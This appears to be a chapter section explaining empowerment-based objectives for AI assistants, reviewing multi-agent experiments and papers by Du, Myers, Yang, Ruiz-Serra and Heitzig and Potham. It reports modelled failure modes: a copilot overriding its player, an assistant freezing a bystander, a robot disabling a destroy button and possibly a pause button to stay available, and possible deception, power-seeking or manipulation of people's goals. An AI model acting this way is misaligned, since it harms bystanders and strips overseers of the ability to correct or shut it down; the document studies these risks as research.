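In the off-switch example, the operator was a fixed 10% risk. Real operators, users and other agents make their own choices, and each one's choices affect how much the others can control. Some researchers have therefore proposed rewarding an AI assistant for a person's empowerment instead of its own.

### Other agents in the channel

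Computing an agent's empowerment when other agents are present requires an assumption about what they will do. The usual method is to average over the actions they might take.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a switch that toggles the same lamp. The lamp is off, and they decide at the same moment whether to flip their switches. If Ben flips half the time, the lamp ends up on half the time whatever Ann does, so her empowerment over the lamp is 0. If he flips 10% of the time, she has 0.53 bits, as with the two-button device. If he never flips, she has 1 bit.

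Ann therefore gains empowerment by making Ben predictable, and the measure doesn't depend on whether her method harms him. She could tape down his switch, which gives her 1 bit every evening and leaves him with none. Or they could take turns, which gives each of them 1 bit every other evening. An agent that maximizes only its own empowerment would tape down the other's switch.

A second agent can reduce the first agent's empowerment even if its behaviour is perfectly predictable. In the three-cell corridor described earlier, an agent in the middle cell has 1.58 bits of empowerment. If a second agent stands still in the left-hand cell and blocks it, the first agent has only two possible outcomes left, or 1 bit.

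Other agents can also increase an agent's empowerment. Suppose Ann and Ben are in separate rooms of four cells each, joined by a gate that is too heavy for one person to lift. Each can reach four cells and so has 2 bits of empowerment. If they lift the gate together and it stays open, each can reach all eight cells and has 3 bits, assuming they can share a cell. Neither has to give anything up, but each must expect the other to lift to see a reason to try. An agent that plans as though everyone else will stand still sees no benefit in lifting.

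### Two pendulums and a flock

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends the linear-Gaussian channel to several agents. Each agent's actions are the signal in its own channel, and everyone else's add to the noise. For an agent that controls a single quantity, with gain σ and power budget P, empowerment is

E = ½ log₂ [ 1 + σ²P / (noise + interference) ]

With a gain of 2, a budget of 1 and noise of variance 1, the agent's empowerment is 1.16 bits. Interference of variance 1 from a neighbour lowers this to 0.79 bits. An agent with several directions to control should put less of its budget where interference is strong, but the interference depends on how the other agents spread their own budgets. The algorithm therefore repeats water-filling for each agent in turn until no agent can increase its empowerment by changing only its own allocation, which is a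 Nash equilibrium.

The interference comes from the other agents' probing actions, so a neighbour that could push hard lowers an agent's calculated empowerment even if the neighbour stands still.

The first test system was a pair of pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent had a motor at its own hinge and measured only its control over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand upright together. Both agents then had high empowerment, but generally less than a dominant agent had, so each would gain more from being the stronger one.

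In another version, the right-hand agent maximized the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum then reached the upright position over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not do so alone. With a stronger right-hand agent, the left pendulum could reach that position with a weaker motor.

The second system was a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed. A built-in rule turned each agent towards the average direction of its neighbours, and each could also steer. Without steering, the flock soon moved in a single direction and the agents' average empowerment over their own headings fell. When every agent steered to maximize its empowerment, the flock split into two streams in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

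A likely reason is that the alignment rule cancels small turns by an agent heading the same way as its neighbours but amplifies small turns by one heading directly against them. Gravity similarly cancels small pushes on a hanging pendulum and amplifies them on an upright one, which is why maximizing empowerment makes pendulums stand upright. In a further run with 100 agents, 99 of them maximized the empowerment of one leader. They lined up with each other and the leader moved in the opposite direction, which fits this explanation.

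These arrangements depend heavily on what the agents measure. In related work from 2019, agents that maximized the number of different views they could reach formed a cohesive flock with a common heading. Both experiments here gave the agents exact knowledge of the dynamics, so they show which arrangements the objective favours but not whether learning agents would find them.

### A person's empowerment as the reward

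The helpful pendulum is a simple case of an assistant whose reward is someone else's empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed training assistants this way:

assistant's reward = ordinary reward + c × person's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the second term. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. Suppose a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, doors B and C lead to different places, and door D leads to the same place as C. The robot should open B and C, since opening A and D as well wouldn't let the person reach anywhere new. A robot that tried to guess the person's destination might open only B when the person wanted C.

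Du and colleagues tested this in a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. They compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. In the harder setting, the person started in the centre with a block on every side:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
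|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant was slower, but it did not guess the person's goal, so it could not act on a wrong guess. The step counts leave out failed trials, so they make the two unreliable assistants look better than they were.

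Computing empowerment was too slow for work with people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the final positions in 10 random simulations. This variance includes spread caused by noise, so it is a reasonable substitute only if noise is similar everywhere. In a study of 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a copilot modified the player's commands to help land a spacecraft. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included the variance term and 17% of the time when it did not. With the term, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They reported feeling more in control too, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

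The improvement came mostly from steadier flight. Because the player and copilot steered the same craft, the variance measured how controllable the craft was, not how much of that control the player had. When c was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have ended the craft's ability to move.

### A version that learns from the person's behaviour

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the idea work in larger environments. They used the person's effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does:

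reward = log [ p(later state | current state, person's action) / p(later state | current state) ]

The assistant learns this ratio by contrastive training, as Song and colleagues later did for language models. If the person's action makes the later state four times as likely, the reward is 2 bits. The assistant maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards, so it also learns to prepare situations in which the person's later actions will matter.

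In the block-moving grid, this method matched the one from 2020 with two blocks and did much better with five, seven or ten. Myers and colleagues then tried Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. Average scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Infers the partner's reward | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
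| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant beat every alternative, although one that acted at random already did fairly well in two kitchens. In one episode, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, following its partner's lead instead of filling a second pot that was nearly full.

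Myers and colleagues also prove that the person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of their effective empowerment. The proof assumes a long horizon, a person who tends to choose better actions, and rewards that favour no part of the world over another. Like the guarantee of Ji and colleagues described earlier, the result applies to an average over possible goals, so it guarantees little for someone with one particular goal.

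Using the person's actual behaviour also has a drawback. A person who always takes the same action in a given state transmits no information there, however well that action serves them. The assistant could in principle get more reward by leading the person into situations where they act less predictably.

Myers and colleagues point out that people often choose to have fewer options. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but they would not want an assistant that discouraged them from having one. Myers and colleagues also warn that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an agent that disempowers its target, such as a political opponent.

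### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that serves one person may take control away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 5 by 5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. The assistant was rewarded either for the user's effective empowerment over three steps or for helping with the user's inferred goal, and neither reward took the bystander into account.

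The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment throughout each episode and compared it with the level under an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 grids for each of four kinds of assistant. The percentages show how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment:

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the inferred goal |
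|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one grid, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner. Even without interfering with the bystander, the assistant could leave them worse off than a random assistant would have.

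The paper counts any decrease in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant that raised it in half the grids and lowered it in the other half would score 50%. Most of the rates are close to 50% or lower, so they show that harm to bystanders is common, but not that these assistants were generally worse for bystanders than random ones. The exception is the 96% rate, which shows that an assistant focused on the user's goal worked against bystanders once it could freeze them.

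Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If so, the low rate depends on that assumption. An assistant that modelled the bystander's real behaviour might find that freezing the bystander gave the user more control, just as Ann gained by making Ben predictable in the lamp example.

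One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 grids where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the grids and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The assistant weighted both people equally, though Yang and colleagues note that there is no objectively correct way to choose the weights.

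### Control over things nobody wants

Even with only one person present, an assistant can increase their empowerment without helping them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a person who has one of four possible goals and three time steps to reach it. The assistant can either make the actions that lead to the goals work, or block those actions and switch on a board of seven toggles that has nothing to do with any goal:

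| Assistant's choice | Person's empowerment, counting whole paths | Counting only final states | Goals the person can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle board | 9 bits | 6 bits | 0 of 4 |
| Help with the goals | 3.70 bits | 2.32 bits | 4 of 4 |

At each of the three steps, the person can flip one of the seven toggles or none, which gives 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. With the goals enabled, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which gives 13 paths. An assistant that maximizes the person's potential empowerment therefore chooses the toggle board, and adding toggles or time would widen the gap without limit.

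An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would do better here. A person who cares only about the four goals never touches the toggles, so the board transmits nothing, while the working goals transmit 2 bits. But if the person flipped the toggles at random, those flips would also count as influence.

Effective empowerment also fails in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' other example, in which a lift serves two floors. It takes the passenger to the floor they chose 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down, in the same way whichever button they pressed. If someone swaps the wires, the lift goes to the wrong floor 90% of the time and never to the right one. The outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about which floor the passenger wanted, because mutual information measures whether different choices have different results, not whether the results are the ones the person wanted.

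The example assumes the passenger keeps pressing the same buttons. A real passenger would soon notice the swap and adapt, so the problem is more serious when people use a system only once or cannot tell that it is miswired.

The general result relates three quantities. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between a person's goal and the path of states that follows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that

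floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

If a person usually attains their goal, and no path fulfils two goals at once, an observer can usually guess the goal from the path. Fano's inequality, a standard result on guessing errors, gives a lower bound on how much information the path must then contain about the goal. With four equally likely goals, each attained 90% of the time, the bound is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. As described earlier, this information cannot exceed the directed information from the person's actions, which in turn cannot exceed empowerment.

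The chain guarantees that a person who can attain many goals has substantial empowerment, but a highly empowered person may be unable to attain any of their goals.

The failures may be rare in practice. In 50,000 randomly generated situations with eight actions and five outcomes, the situation with the highest goal revelation also had higher empowerment than about 98% of the alternatives, on average. But the simulation left out both problems in the examples, because every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was miswired. Real environments contain many things that people could control but have no interest in controlling.

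### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power directly in terms of goals:

power = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

The sum runs over a list of possible goals g. C_g is the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, and ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can attain any of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The robot needs a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal, but it does not need to know which goal the person has.

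Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this formula from a set of axioms, three of which matter most. First, adding a goal that the person cannot attain must not change their power. Second, making a likely goal more likely must increase their power, even if a less likely goal becomes less likely by the same amount. Third, their total power across two situations that do not affect each other must be the sum of their power in each.

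Unlike empowerment, this measure favours goals that can be reached reliably. Suppose a person can choose which of two coins to toss, and the four possible results are four different goals. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the person controls only which coin is tossed. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, each goal has a probability of ½ and contributes ¼ to a sum of 1, so the person's power is 0 bits.

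Further axioms determine how to combine the power of several people:

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × person's power)

where ξ sets how strongly the measure favours people with little power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each. If an assistant took away one person's last bit, no gain for the other could make up for it, because the sum would rise from 1 to more than 1 and total power would fall. The plain sum that Yang and colleagues tried would have accepted this exchange as soon as the other person gained more than 1 bit. The protection has limits, however. With ξ = 1, large enough gains for two other people could compensate for one person's loss.

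The robot then aims for high total power over time, but it takes better actions more often instead of always taking the best one, in case the measure leaves out something important about power.

### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in several small models. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but theirs accounts for people making more mistakes when they have more options. In their model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, and the person would pick the right one only 53% of the time. A larger ζ reduces both the number of options and the mistakes.

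The robot also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the goal's value by 1%, the discounted probability that they attain their goal is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. A second request lowers the probability slightly, because the person is more likely to reject a correct command by mistake.

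Rewarding the robot for human power does not remove the incentive to resist shutdown described earlier. Any resistance now comes from the incentive to stay available to help people, rather than to preserve its own control. In most versions of the model, the robot leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It may disable the pause button too if its help is valuable enough or if it expects people to pause it often.

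So far there is little experimental evidence. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in one small grid, where a locked door separated a person from part of it. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The 2026 paper contains no experiments.

Heitzig and Potham list other behaviour that their objective might encourage. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. It might become much more powerful than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. If its model of the world were inaccurate, it might also calculate that it was empowering people when it was not. Heitzig and Potham describe the approach as possibly safer than maximizing an ordinary reward and call for independent researchers to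 try to break it.

The list of goals is another weak point. A coarse list can leave out the toggle board, but the board becomes valuable again if every arrangement of its toggles counts as a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or goal-based power is a safe objective by itself. They warn that a robot rewarded for goal-based power could manipulate the choice of goals.
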